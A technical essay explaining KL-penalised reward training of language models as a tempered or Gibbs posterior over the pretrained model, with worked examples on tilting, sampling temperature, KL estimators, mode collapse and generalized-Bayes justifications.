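# The Aligned Model as a Tempered Posterior over a Pretrained Prior

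## What does it mean to call an aligned model a posterior?

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole response. To turn such a program into an assistant, companies usually train it to predict an enormous body of existing text, then train it again to raise some score of how good its responses are. The second round of training is meant to align the model, and the result is called an aligned model whether or not the training worked.

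In Bayesian statistics, a posterior is a probability distribution revised in light of data. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that a standard version of the second stage of training aims at a distribution with the same formula as a posterior, with the original model in place of the prior. They wrote that aligning a model with a reward "is essentially a Bayesian inference problem". Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, describes the same distribution as a Gibbs posterior, a broader kind that statisticians use when they have a measure of loss but no full probability model of their data. If the resemblance goes beyond the formula, many statistical results apply to AI assistants.

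### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text and produces the base model. The pretrained prior is the base model's distribution over text, before any training on rewards. It is as mixed as the text the model was trained on, with textbook answers next to advertising copy, threats and confident nonsense. According to *The persona selection model*, the base model can simulate a vast range of real and fictional characters. A mode is a component of the prior that produces one recognisable kind of behaviour, such as honest help or deception.

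Developers often continue with supervised fine-tuning, which is more prediction training on a smaller set of good demonstrations. They then need a way to score responses. People find it hard to grade texts consistently on a numerical scale and much easier to pick the best of several, so an early and influential experiment at OpenAI relied on choices. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a passage and trained a second network to predict their picks. That network is a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x,y). Five thousand such choices were enough for changing the style of a text.

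The usual link between people's choices and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It sets the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 at exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2)), where r1 and r2 are the responses' rewards. This probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. A response that scores one point higher wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88%. Rewards can also come from an automatic verifier instead of people. In *GIST* (2026), as in much recent work on mathematics and code, the verifier gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to an incorrect one.

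Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model so that its responses earn more reward. Maximizing reward alone is a problem because, as Korbak and colleagues observe, the distribution with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response, or on the few that tie for first place. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, the forum version of their paper, reproduces an example in which the reward was 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". The trained model mentioned Paris as often as possible, although one mention would have earned the full reward.

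So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed starting point, the reference model, written π0. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is often the model after supervised fine-tuning. Training then aims to maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model, reference model).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the trained model, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to hold the divergence at 10 nats when they trained a model to write cheerful continuations of 24 tokens. At that divergence, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as probable under the trained model as under the reference model, so a penalised model can still move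 far from its reference.

In that experiment, Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The human judges rated only style, so the reference model supplied information about good responses that the reward lacked, which is roughly what a statistician expects of a prior.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose a drawer holds nine fair coins and one coin with heads on both sides. Someone takes a coin at random, tosses it three times and sees three heads. The prior is the probability of each possibility before the tosses, which is 0.9 for a fair coin and 0.1 for the two-headed one. The likelihood is the probability of the data under each possibility, which is 1/8 for a fair coin and 1 for the two-headed one. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood, which gives 0.1125 and 0.1, and divides both by their sum to get the posterior, about 0.53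 for the fair coin and 0.47 for the other. The results are degrees of belief because they come from one joint probability model of coins and tosses, conditioned on what happened.

Often nobody has such a model. An economist who wants the median income of a city may not know the whole distribution of incomes, but can still measure how badly a proposed median θ fits an observed income, for instance by the distance between them. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, proposed using such a loss in place of the likelihood. The new distribution is the prior multiplied by exp(−loss) and rescaled. When the loss is the negative logarithm of a true likelihood, exp(−loss) equals that likelihood, and the update is Bayes' rule.

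A Gibbs posterior has this form with an added weight η on the loss. Statisticians call η the learning rate, but it is unrelated to the gradient descent step size, which machine-learning engineers also call the learning rate. Martin and Syring (2022), in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*, stress that the construction mimics Bayes' formula but is not based on a joint probability model.

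### The two formulas side by side

For any β above zero, exactly one distribution maximises reward minus penalty, by a short proof:

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The operation on the right is the reward tilt. It multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and then divides by Z(x), the sum of all those products, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The Gibbs posterior is

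posterior(θ) = prior(θ) × exp(−η × loss(θ)) / constant.

| | Tilted model | Gibbs posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities range over | responses y to a prompt x | values of an unknown quantity θ |
| Starting distribution | reference model | prior |
| Score | reward, higher is better | loss, lower is better |
| Weight on the score | 1/β | η |
| Rescaling constant | Z(x), one for each prompt | one for each data set |

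Setting the loss to minus the reward and η to 1/β turns one formula into the other. The objectives also match. Bissiri and colleagues obtain their posterior by minimising expected loss plus the KL divergence from the prior. Reversing the sign of the reward-training objective and dividing it by β gives the same sum.

The top row of the table shows a difference in kind between the two. The median income of a city is an unknown fact that more data would help estimate, whereas a response is something the model produces, so there is no true response to discover. In Martin and Syring's definition, the total loss also grows with the number of observations, so the data eventually outweigh the prior. A response has a single reward, which does not accumulate in this way.

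The tilted distribution has several names in machine learning. *GIST* calls it the "Gibbs target", and *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls it the "Gibbs policy". Fan calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood", which is an apt term because nothing in the set-up makes it the probability of any data.

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it is expensive. It disappears when one compares two responses to the same prompt:

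log odds of y1 over y2 in the tilted model = log odds in the reference model + (r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)) / β

This is the odds form. Rafailov and colleagues built their training method on the cancellation because it lets them fit a model to human comparisons without a separate reward model. The odds form also implies that adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. Two responses with equal rewards keep the odds they had in the reference model, so a verifier that returns only 1 or 0 raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Because the tilt multiplies probabilities, a response with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. The tilt therefore cannot enlarge the distribution's support, which is the set of responses with more than zero probability.

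### A worked example

For example, the reference model might respond to a prompt helpfully with probability 0.60, evasively with probability 0.39 and harmfully with probability 0.01. The rewards for these responses are 1, 0 and −1. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the probabilities by e (about 2.718), 1 and 1/e (about 0.368), giving 1.631, 0.39 and 0.0037. Dividing each product by their sum, 2.025, gives the fourth column below. At β = 0.25, the multipliers are e⁴ (about 54.6), 1 and e⁻⁴.

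| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.60 | 1 | 0.806 | 0.988 |
| Evasive | 0.39 | 0 | 0.193 | 0.012 |
| Harmful | 0.01 | −1 | 0.0018 | 0.0000055 |

The odds form gives the same answer faster. Helpful starts at 60 to 1 over harmful, and its reward is two points higher. At β = 1 the odds grow by a factor of e², to about 443 to 1, and at β = 0.25 they grow by a factor of e⁸, to about 179,000 to 1.

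At β = 1, the optimum leaves the evasive response with nearly a fifth of the probability because always giving the better, helpful response would increase the divergence penalty more than the reward. A model that always gave the helpful response would have an average reward of 1, but its divergence from the reference model would be 0.51 nats, for a net score of 0.49, which is worse than the 0.59 scored with no training at all. The tilted model has an average reward of 0.80 and a penalty of 0.10, for a net score of about 0.71. With β at 0.25, the penalty is small enough that always being helpful scores 0.872, just short of the tilted model's 0.875.

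Real prompts allow far more than three responses. The arithmetic still holds if "harmful" stands for a class of responses with the same reward, because the tilt multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. The calculation gets harder when rewards vary within the class.

### Three meanings of "temperature"

In physics, a Gibbs distribution gives the probability of each state of a system, and raising the temperature spreads the probability more evenly. Writers on language models and statistics have borrowed the word "temperature" for at least three different numbers.

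β is the temperature of the reward tilt. A small β gives the reward more force and a sharper distribution, and the reference probabilities enter the formula unchanged whatever its value. *GIFT* (2026) accordingly calls its reciprocal the "inverse temperature" on the reward.

In a second usage, statisticians who distrust their own models raise the likelihood to a power, usually below 1, so that the data count for less. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, list the names for the result, which are power posterior, fractional posterior and α-posterior. In the coin example, a power of one half makes three heads count as one and a half, and the probability of a fair coin rises from 0.53 to 0.76. The power has the same place in the formula as η, and so as 1/β. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power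 posteriors*, note that people call the power itself the "temperature", so a higher temperature gives the data more weight, whereas a higher β gives the reward less. A likelihood also has a natural power of 1, at which the formula is Bayes' rule, while rewards have no natural unit, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, rescaled theirs to have mean 0 and variance 1.

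Sampling temperature, T, is a setting used at generation time. The sampler raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so a T below 1 favours likely tokens. This acts on the finished model, which already combines the reference probabilities and the reward. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, makes the corresponding distinction in Bayesian statistics between a "tempered" posterior, which scales only the likelihood, and a "cold" posterior, which scales both the likelihood and the prior.

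The distinction makes a large difference for rare responses. In the example at β = 1, with each response treated as a single token, halving β doubles the weight on the reward and lowers the probability of the harmful response to 0.00028. Sampling at T = 0.5 also doubles the weight on the reward, but it squares the reference odds too, from 60 to 1 against the harmful response to 3,600 to 1, and the probability falls to 0.0000048. Nearly all of the extra reduction comes from the response being rare in the reference model. If the harmful response had been the more common one there, squaring the reference odds would have made it more likely.

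For responses longer than one token, the match with a cold posterior is only approximate. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that lowering the temperature token by token is not the same as raising the probability of the whole response to a power. *Power-SMC* (2026) explains that the first procedure rescales the probabilities at every token and the second only once. Suppose a response starts with token A 40% of the time, with only one possible continuation, and with token B 60% of the time, with three equally likely continuations. Sampling at T = 0.5 squares 0.4 and 0.6, and after rescaling, B is still more likely, at 69%. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives 0.16 for the one that starts with A and 0.04 for each of the three that start with B, so A becomes more likely, at 57%.

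Developers can also apply a temperature to the pretrained model before reward training starts. In their news-summarisation runs, Ziegler and colleagues used T = 0.5, which sharpened only the prior, and a separate β of 0.1 in the penalty.

### How far does the match go?

People agree on the algebra but disagree about what it means. In the comments on the forum version of Korbak and colleagues' paper, one person called the KL penalty an optimisation hack and argued that a model should simply give the best response, with any wish for variety written into the reward. Another thought it very important that the trained model correspond to the original one conditioned on something, partly because human feedback on hard questions may never be good enough to optimise without restraint. Korbak and colleagues traced the disagreement to whether one wants a language model to be a decision-maker acting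 in the world or a model of a distribution over texts.

Statisticians also distinguish posteriors that express belief from those that only trade expected loss against distance from a baseline. Results proved for one use of the formula can fail in another. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) applies a Gibbs posterior to altered inputs for a classifier. It states that the known guarantees concern estimates of a parameter θ, and it claims no analogous guarantee for altered inputs. A language model's responses aren't parameters either, so the known guarantees may not apply to them.

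Interpreting an aligned model as a posterior matters most when the prior is bad. Statisticians call a prior misspecified when it gives too little, too much or no weight to the possibilities that matter, and a prior pretrained on human text gives some weight to threats and lies. The tilted model and the Gibbs posterior have the same formula, so the question is which conclusions about Gibbs posteriors also hold for aligned models, and what those conclusions imply when harmful or deceptive modes of the prior earn high reward.

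## Does reward training produce the tilted distribution?

Reward training would produce the tilted distribution if it maximised its objective perfectly. Actual training changes a network's weights in small steps, using a limited number of sampled responses, and can stop well short of the maximum. Statistical results about the tilted distribution apply to a real assistant only to the extent that its training came close to producing that distribution.

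### The optimum in a few lines

Fix a prompt and let π be any distribution over responses to it. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward of each response:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z

Now average this over responses drawn from π and subtract the penalty, which is β times the average of log(π(y)/π0(y)). The terms in π0 cancel, leaving

average reward − β KL(π, π0) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

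Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives essentially this proof. The term β log Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. So π* is the only maximiser, and any other distribution scores lower by β times its KL divergence from π*.

In the earlier example with helpful, evasive and harmful responses, the tilted model's net score at β = 1 is log Z = 0.705. A model that always gives the helpful response has a net score of 0.489. The difference, 0.216, equals that model's divergence from the tilted model.

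### Approximating a distribution that nobody can compute

Nobody can compute Z exactly, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10^112 responses of 24 tokens. But Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, so sampling gives an estimate. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) used such sampled averages to predict how much reward the optimum would gain. Their predictions usually stabilized with fewer than a thousand responses per prompt, though they stabilized more slowly at small β, where a few high-reward responses dominate the average.

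Even knowing Z exactly would not be enough to generate a response from the tilted model one token at a time. That requires the probability of each next token, which under π* depends on the average of exp(r/β) over every way the response could continue.

Training avoids the problem because β log Z is constant for each prompt, so any change to π that raises the objective also brings π closer to π*. This strategy is called variational inference, which searches a family of manageable distributions for the one closest to a distribution that can't be computed. Korbak and colleagues identified penalised reward training as a case of variational inference where the evidence is the invented event that the model is optimal. They argue for distinguishing two kinds of failure. The target may be wrong because the reward does not capture what people want, or the target may be right but poorly approximated.

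"Closest" here means having the smallest KL(π, π*), which machine-learning researchers call the reverse KL. It averages over the trained model's responses, so it grows large if the model often gives responses that are very rare under the target, but stays modest if the model omits many of the target's responses. The forward KL, KL(π*, π), averages over the target's responses instead, and becomes infinite if the model gives any of them zero probability.

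### Prior or optimisation aid?

The derivation shows the penalty's effect, but people can still disagree about its purpose. In the comments on the forum version of Korbak and colleagues' paper, the commenter who called the penalty a hack argued for keeping it on practical grounds, because it keeps the model trying varied responses and slows the model's changes enough for the reward model to remain accurate. On this view, closeness to web text has no value of its own. Another commenter pointed out that developers can remove the penalty if their algorithm limits the size of each update.

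The commenter on the other side suggested that people may want a language model to predict the world well. If so, there is a principled reason to keep the model close to the data.

Korbak and colleagues also argue from results. Maximising reward without a divergence term makes text repetitive, whereas generative distributional control, which minimises divergence from a target without reinforcement learning, performs about as well as penalised training. They attribute the benefit to the divergence. This is good evidence that having a target distribution helps, but weaker evidence that the reference model should be treated as a prior, since a penalty that only kept training stable would also prevent repetitive text.

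### Other routes to the same target

Direct preference optimisation, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, uses the odds form in reverse. Solving it for the difference in reward gives

r(y1) − r(y2) = β log(π(y1)/π0(y1)) − β log(π(y2)/π0(y2)).

The method puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts π to maximise the probability of people's recorded choices. If the choices follow that model, the comparisons cover all the responses, and the network is flexible enough, the result is the tilted distribution for people's underlying rewards. Real data sets contain a finite number of comparisons, so many of the odds depend on how the network generalises.

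Reward-weighted fine-tuning draws responses from the reference model and trains on them as demonstrations, each weighted by exp(r/β). Fan proves that this minimises the forward KL from the tilted distribution. Fan describes PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, as approximating the same minimisation. But by the identity above, penalised reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL. The two directions have the same optimum only if the network can represent π* exactly.

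The weighting wastes most of the samples when good responses are rare. If one response in a thousand gets a reward of 1, the rest get 0, and β is 0.1, the successful response has a weight of about 22,000 and each of the others has a weight of 1. The usual formula, which Fan also uses, gives the thousand responses an effective sample size of about 1.1.

Best-of-N sampling requires no training of the language model. A program draws N responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. If ties are negligible and each response is individually rare, the chance of returning y is about

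N × π0(y) × F(y)^(N−1),

where F(y) is the share of the reference model's responses that score below y. This is also a reward tilt, with log F(y) as the reward and N − 1 in place of 1/β. Only a response's rank matters, not the size of its lead. The divergence from the reference model is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 nats for N = 16.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple compared these methods with the highest reward possible at each divergence. They estimated this frontier from 10,000 reference responses per prompt, for a one-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts and a seven-billion-parameter model that answers prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. Best-of-N was on or near the frontier for every N they tried, up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, which scores each response against others to the same prompt) were well below it at every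 divergence, even though the researchers searched widely for good settings and reported the best runs.

The derivation lets us calculate a distance from this shortfall. When a model and a tilted distribution diverge equally from the reference model, the model's average reward is lower than the tilted distribution's by β × KL(π, π*). So the PPO and GRPO models were measurably different from the tilted distributions they were supposed to approach. Best-of-N was probably close to a tilted distribution, at least at moderate β. When β is very small, the divergence can be large even if the shortfall in reward is tiny.

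The same paper helps explain why average reward during training rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, a question Korbak and colleagues had left open. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the optimum's gain in reward over the reference model is exactly β times the sum of the forward and reverse divergences between the two. When the tilt is weak, each divergence is about the variance of the reward divided by 2β². The gain is then proportional to the square root of the divergence, so the tilt predicts the observed pattern near the reference model.

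Fan compared methods under equal computing budgets, using a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and mathematics problems with checkable answers. Out of 256 problems, the original model solved 83 and a version with a supervised warm-up solved 91. Further training raised the score to 97 with GRPO, 100 with ordinary fine-tuning on answers and 106 with a method related to reward-weighted fine-tuning. The 95% interval for the difference between the reward-weighted method and the strongest standard one ran from −5.5 to +6.25 percentage points, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. Accuracy is also weak evidence that any of the models reached the tilted distribution, because very different distributions can solve the same number of problems.

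In a separate test, Fan compared the directions in which the methods moved the network's weights, using a cosine that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. PPO and GRPO agreed almost perfectly when the sampled responses came from a distribution anchored to the reference model. Without the anchor, the cosine fell to between 0.11 and 0.36. Even with the anchor, the cosine between reward-weighted fine-tuning and GRPO was only 0.1 to 0.2. Methods with the same target can therefore take different paths to it, and if training stops partway, the resulting model can depend on the method.

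### The penalty that training actually applies

The KL penalty is an average over all responses, so training programs have to estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that some common ways of estimating it change what the training optimises.

One estimate, K1, is the log ratio log(π/π0) for each sampled token. Another, K3, is u − 1 − log u, where u = π0/π, and it usually varies less. A program can subtract either estimate from the reward, where it is treated as a constant, or add it to the loss, which gradient descent reduces, and differentiate it. Both estimates are correct on average, but only one of the four combinations of estimate and placement gives the correct gradient, the direction in which training should move the weights.

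| Estimate | Where it goes | Gradient of the KL penalty | Training in Shah and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct on average | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Biased | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

When K1 is added to the loss, its expected gradient is zero, so it adds noise without pulling the model towards the reference model. A developer could set β to 1 and believe the model is tightly constrained while in effect training it without a penalty.

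GRPO popularized using K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues compared this with using K1 in the reward by training two models of seven and eight billion parameters on competition mathematics. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward did better on every test. Its average relative improvement for the Qwen model was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, which were outside the training material. For the Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%.

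The bias also changes the target. Shah and colleagues show that K3 in the loss amounts to a forward KL penalty at each token. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out the optimum for a forward penalty on whole responses:

π(y) = β π0(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This optimum also reweights the reference model by reward, but not exponentially, and low-reward responses survive much better. In the three-response example at β = 0.25, with each response treated as a single token, the harmful response has a probability of 0.12% under the forward penalty and 0.00055% under the reward tilt. Anyone who applied the posterior formula to a model trained with the forward penalty would underestimate the harmful response by a factor of about 200.

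### Why responses become less varied

Reward training often reduces the variety of a model's responses, an effect known as mode collapse. This may happen because the target distribution itself has little variety, or because training fails to reach a varied target.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue against the target using the odds form. If two responses are equally common in the reference model and one scores 0.1 higher, the tilt makes that one exp(0.1/β) times as likely. At β = 0.001, a setting they describe as common, this is e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43. A perfectly trained model would in practice give only the higher-scoring response, even if people could barely tell the two apart. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse in the sense that every response keeps some probability above zero, but users will never see a response with odds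 of 1 in 10^43.

Equal rewards cause a different problem, because they leave the reference odds unchanged at every β. If one correct answer starts out 15 times as common as another, it stays 15 times as common. A rarer response can become more likely than a common one only if its reward is higher. In one of the paper's simulations, two good responses have rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the reference model is about 6.7 times as likely to produce the lower-reward one. The two become equally likely when β is about 0.13, which is the reward gap divided by the log of that ratio. The higher-reward response is more likely only when β is below that value.

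GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward to produce a more varied target. Their method gives good responses a bonus that grows with their rarity in the reference model, so that all responses above a quality threshold end up equally likely. In Bayesian terms, it cancels the prior among good responses and keeps it elsewhere. They tested the method by rewarding a three-billion-parameter model for writing either 1 or 2. With the ordinary reward, all but one run settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the model wrote more often at the start. With the modified reward, many runs produced both answers about equally often.

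This experiment supports the remedy better than the diagnosis. The two answers earned equal rewards, so the target kept the odds they had in the reference model. Unless those odds were already extreme, a model that wrote only 1 had moved away from its target. Any run that settled on 2 had ended on the answer that was less likely under the target. Something in the training process must have added to the collapse.

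Dymetman attributes the loss of variety to limits on what the network can represent. With a verifier that returns 1 or 0, lowering β brings the tilted distribution towards the reference model conditioned on being correct, which keeps all the reference model's variety among correct answers. However, a network may be unable to represent that distribution. Training then compares the models it can represent by their accuracy minus β times their divergence from the reference model. At small β, a slightly more accurate model scores higher even if it has much less variety. A model that writes token by token can easily memorise one correct answer, but spreading probability over all the correct answers in the right proportions can be hard.

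Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The trained model is a bigram model, which chooses each token by looking only at the one before, so it cannot use the first token when choosing the third. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The reference model conditioned on correctness puts about 49% on the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222.

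The limits of the bigram model can explain the narrowing to three sequences but not the narrowing to one. A bigram model can learn to copy the previous token and then produce 000, 111 and 222 in the reference model's proportions. Such a model is always correct and diverges less from the reference model than one that writes only 000, so it scores higher on the objective at every β above zero. Gradient ascent therefore failed to find the best bigram model. Dymetman distinguishes limits of the model family from failures of optimisation and regards the former as more fundamental, but both seem necessary to explain the toy example.

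A weak penalty also puts little pressure on training to recover lost variety. Suppose a model keeps only 1% of the target's probability, in the right proportions. Its divergence from the target is log 100, or 4.6 nats. At β = 0.001, this lowers the training objective by 0.0046 points of reward, about as much as one more wrong answer in 200.

Dymetman cites several studies in which models trained with verifiers became more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to find a correct answer in many attempts, sometimes falling below the original model. With a reward of 1 or 0, the tilted distribution raises the chance of a correct answer on every prompt where the reference model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so it also raises the chance of at least one success in any number of attempts. A model that falls below its reference model on the training prompts has therefore not learned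 the tilted distribution. On new prompts, the cause could also be poor generalisation, because the objective only covers the training prompts. Small reward gaps can make a perfectly trained model monotonous, but they can't make it less likely than the reference model to find a correct answer.

### Training without a penalty

Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty because they think it holds back long chains of reasoning. In Shah and colleagues' stable runs, a lower β also gave better scores, so developers have a practical reason to reduce it.

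At β = 0 the derivation no longer applies. Dymetman points out that with a 1-or-0 reward, every distribution over correct answers then gets a perfect score, whether it repeats one answer or keeps the reference model's full variety. Letting β shrink towards zero is different, because any positive penalty, however small, makes one distribution the best. With no penalty, the reference model is absent from the objective and matters only as the starting point for training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself creates pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing it. It proposes dividing each reward by the model's current probability of that outcome, which removes the advantage of answers that are already common. A developer could then use the penalty only to keep the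 model near its reference.

A model trained without a penalty may still resemble its reference model, because training started there and took a limited number of small steps. The penalty can also be useful just for keeping training stable. Large training runs often save time by sampling responses from a slightly outdated copy of the model, and none of the four combinations in the table gives a correct gradient then. Even so, Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss kept such runs stable, while training without a penalty was unstable. This supports the commenter who regarded the penalty as an optimisation aid.

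When β is zero, the posterior interpretation no longer applies, because the weight on the reward, 1/β, has no finite value. The odds form no longer relates the trained model's odds to the reference model's. Two runs with the same reference model and reward can end with different probabilities for the same harmful response, and developers can only learn those probabilities by testing each model.

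## When is updating by a loss a change of belief?

In the coin example, the posterior probability of 0.47 for the two-headed coin is a degree of belief that a gambler could use to set odds. In the example with three responses, the tilted model's probability of 0.193 for an evasive response is how often the model will be evasive. The same formula produces both numbers. Statisticians disagree about when the formula yields a belief if a loss replaces the likelihood, and the answer affects how much Bayesian reasoning applies to an aligned model.

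### Why the update has to be exponential

Bissiri and colleagues argue that updating by a loss expresses belief. They hold that there must be a right way to update beliefs about an unknown θ, such as a city's median income, even if nobody has a probability model for the data. They assume that the update depends only on the prior and the loss, and look for rules that meet a few requirements.

The main requirement is that updating on one income and then another gives the same result as updating on both at once with their losses added. Many rules fail this requirement. For example, suppose a rule divides the prior weight of each value of θ by 1 + loss. If two incomes each have a loss of 1, the rule divides the weight by 4 when they are used one at a time, but by 3 when they are used together. An exponential rule, which multiplies the weight by exp(−loss), meets the requirement because exp(−1)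 × exp(−1) = exp(−2).

The other requirements are milder. A larger loss must lower a value's probability, and a loss that is the same for every value must leave the probabilities unchanged. Updating and then ruling out some values must give the same result as ruling them out first.

Bissiri and Walker (2018), in *A Definition of Conditional Probability with Non-Stochastic Information*, give a short proof that only the exponential rule meets the requirements. Let φ(l, t) be the new odds of one value against another, where t is the old odds and l is the difference in their losses. With three possible values, the odds of A against C equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C, both before and after the update. When B and C have the same loss, this implies φ(l, t) = φ(l, 1) × t. The loss therefore multiplies the odds by a factor that does not depend on the prior. Updating in steps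 then requires the factor for a loss difference of l + h to equal the product of the factors for l and h. The only decreasing functions with this property have the form exp(−λl), with λ > 0. This λ is the learning rate η, and the requirements do not determine its size.

Bissiri and colleagues also derive the formula by treating the report of a belief as a decision, which raises the worry that the result is only a decision. They reply that if one distribution has a lower expected loss on the true population than another, it would be incoherent to prefer the other as a statement of belief. This reply is weak because the criterion measures how good a distribution is for picking a value of θ, not how well it expresses uncertainty. If the true median income is 50,000, a distribution that puts all its probability on 51,000 will usually have a lower expected loss than one that spreads it evenly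 from 40,000 to 60,000, even though the first gives the true value no probability.

The argument's great advantage is that the information need not be random. Bissiri and colleagues consider an expert who declares that θ is close to 0. Nobody has a probability model of what experts declare, but a loss proportional to θ² is enough for an update. Bissiri and Walker imagine a bookmaker who has set probabilities for a six-horse race when it starts to rain. To use Bayes' rule, the bookmaker needs the probability of rain given each horse's victory, whereas the loss-based rule only requires the bookmaker to judge how much the rain counts against each horse.

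This is the best case for treating a reward as information, since a reward is also a score without a probability model. But the bookmaker's probabilities are about which of the six horses will win, whereas no event after reward training makes one response the winner.

### Justifications without belief

PAC-Bayes theory ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") reaches the same formula from a different aim. It considers someone who will draw θ at random from a distribution and then incur the loss on new data. Zhang proved a bound on that future loss, which Martin and Syring present in their review. In some applications, and for small enough η, the expected loss on new data is on average no greater than the average of

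observed loss per observation + KL(distribution, prior) / (ηn),

where n is the number of observations. The distribution that minimises this sum is the Gibbs posterior. In *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007), Catoni proves bounds that hold with high probability for every posterior at once, so they remain valid for a distribution that someone picks after seeing the data.

The prior in these bounds need not be anyone's belief. A badly placed prior increases the KL term and weakens the guarantee, but the guarantee still holds. Bissiri and colleagues accept that both approaches give the same distribution, but object that minimising a bound gives no reason to call the result a belief.

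Martin and Syring find the coherence argument insufficient. In their view, a Gibbs posterior is useful only if the conclusions people draw from it are reliable over repeated data sets. For example, an interval with 95% posterior probability should contain the true value for about 95% of the data sets that might have arisen. The formula does not ensure this, because doubling the loss narrows the interval without changing the data or the best-fitting value.

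In *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference*, Frazier, Drovandi and Kohn (2023) confirm that these intervals generally lack their stated coverage, and add that every existing method for restoring it, including their own, gives up coherence in the sense of Bissiri and colleagues. An example from Martin and Syring suggests one reason why coverage and coherence conflict. In their simulations, the η that gives correct coverage falls as the number of patients grows. A statistician who tunes η this way will therefore use a smaller value when updating on all the patients together than when updating on two groups of them in turn.

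Both justifications assume repeated data about a fixed target, but a single prompt with a known reward for each response provides neither the data nor the target.

### Belief posteriors and decision posteriors

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, draw an exact line between the two interpretations. A belief posterior comes from conditioning a joint probability model on data, so its probabilities are degrees of belief. A decision posterior is a distribution that someone chooses because it trades expected loss against distance from a baseline. They prove that a Gibbs posterior is a belief posterior if and only if

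loss(θ, x) = −(1/η) × log p(x | θ) + c(x),

where p(x | θ) is a probability distribution over the possible data x for each θ, and c(x) may depend on the data but not on θ.

The Gibbs update and Bayes' rule start from the same prior, so they give the same posterior for every possible data set only if exp(−η × loss) and p(x | θ) differ by a factor that does not involve θ. Taking logarithms gives the formula. Conversely, if the formula holds, c(x) cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, so the two posteriors are the same.

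It is hard to meet the requirement that p(x | θ) add up to 1 over all the data that could have occurred. McAlinn and Takanashi give the example of measurements y centred on zero with an unknown spread σ, and a loss equal to the sum of y²/(2σ²). This looks like the logarithm of a bell curve, but it lacks the term n log σ, which makes the bell curve's total probability 1. Without that term the loss always falls as σ grows, so updating by it favours a larger spread whatever the measurements are, which is not a reasonable way to form beliefs about σ.

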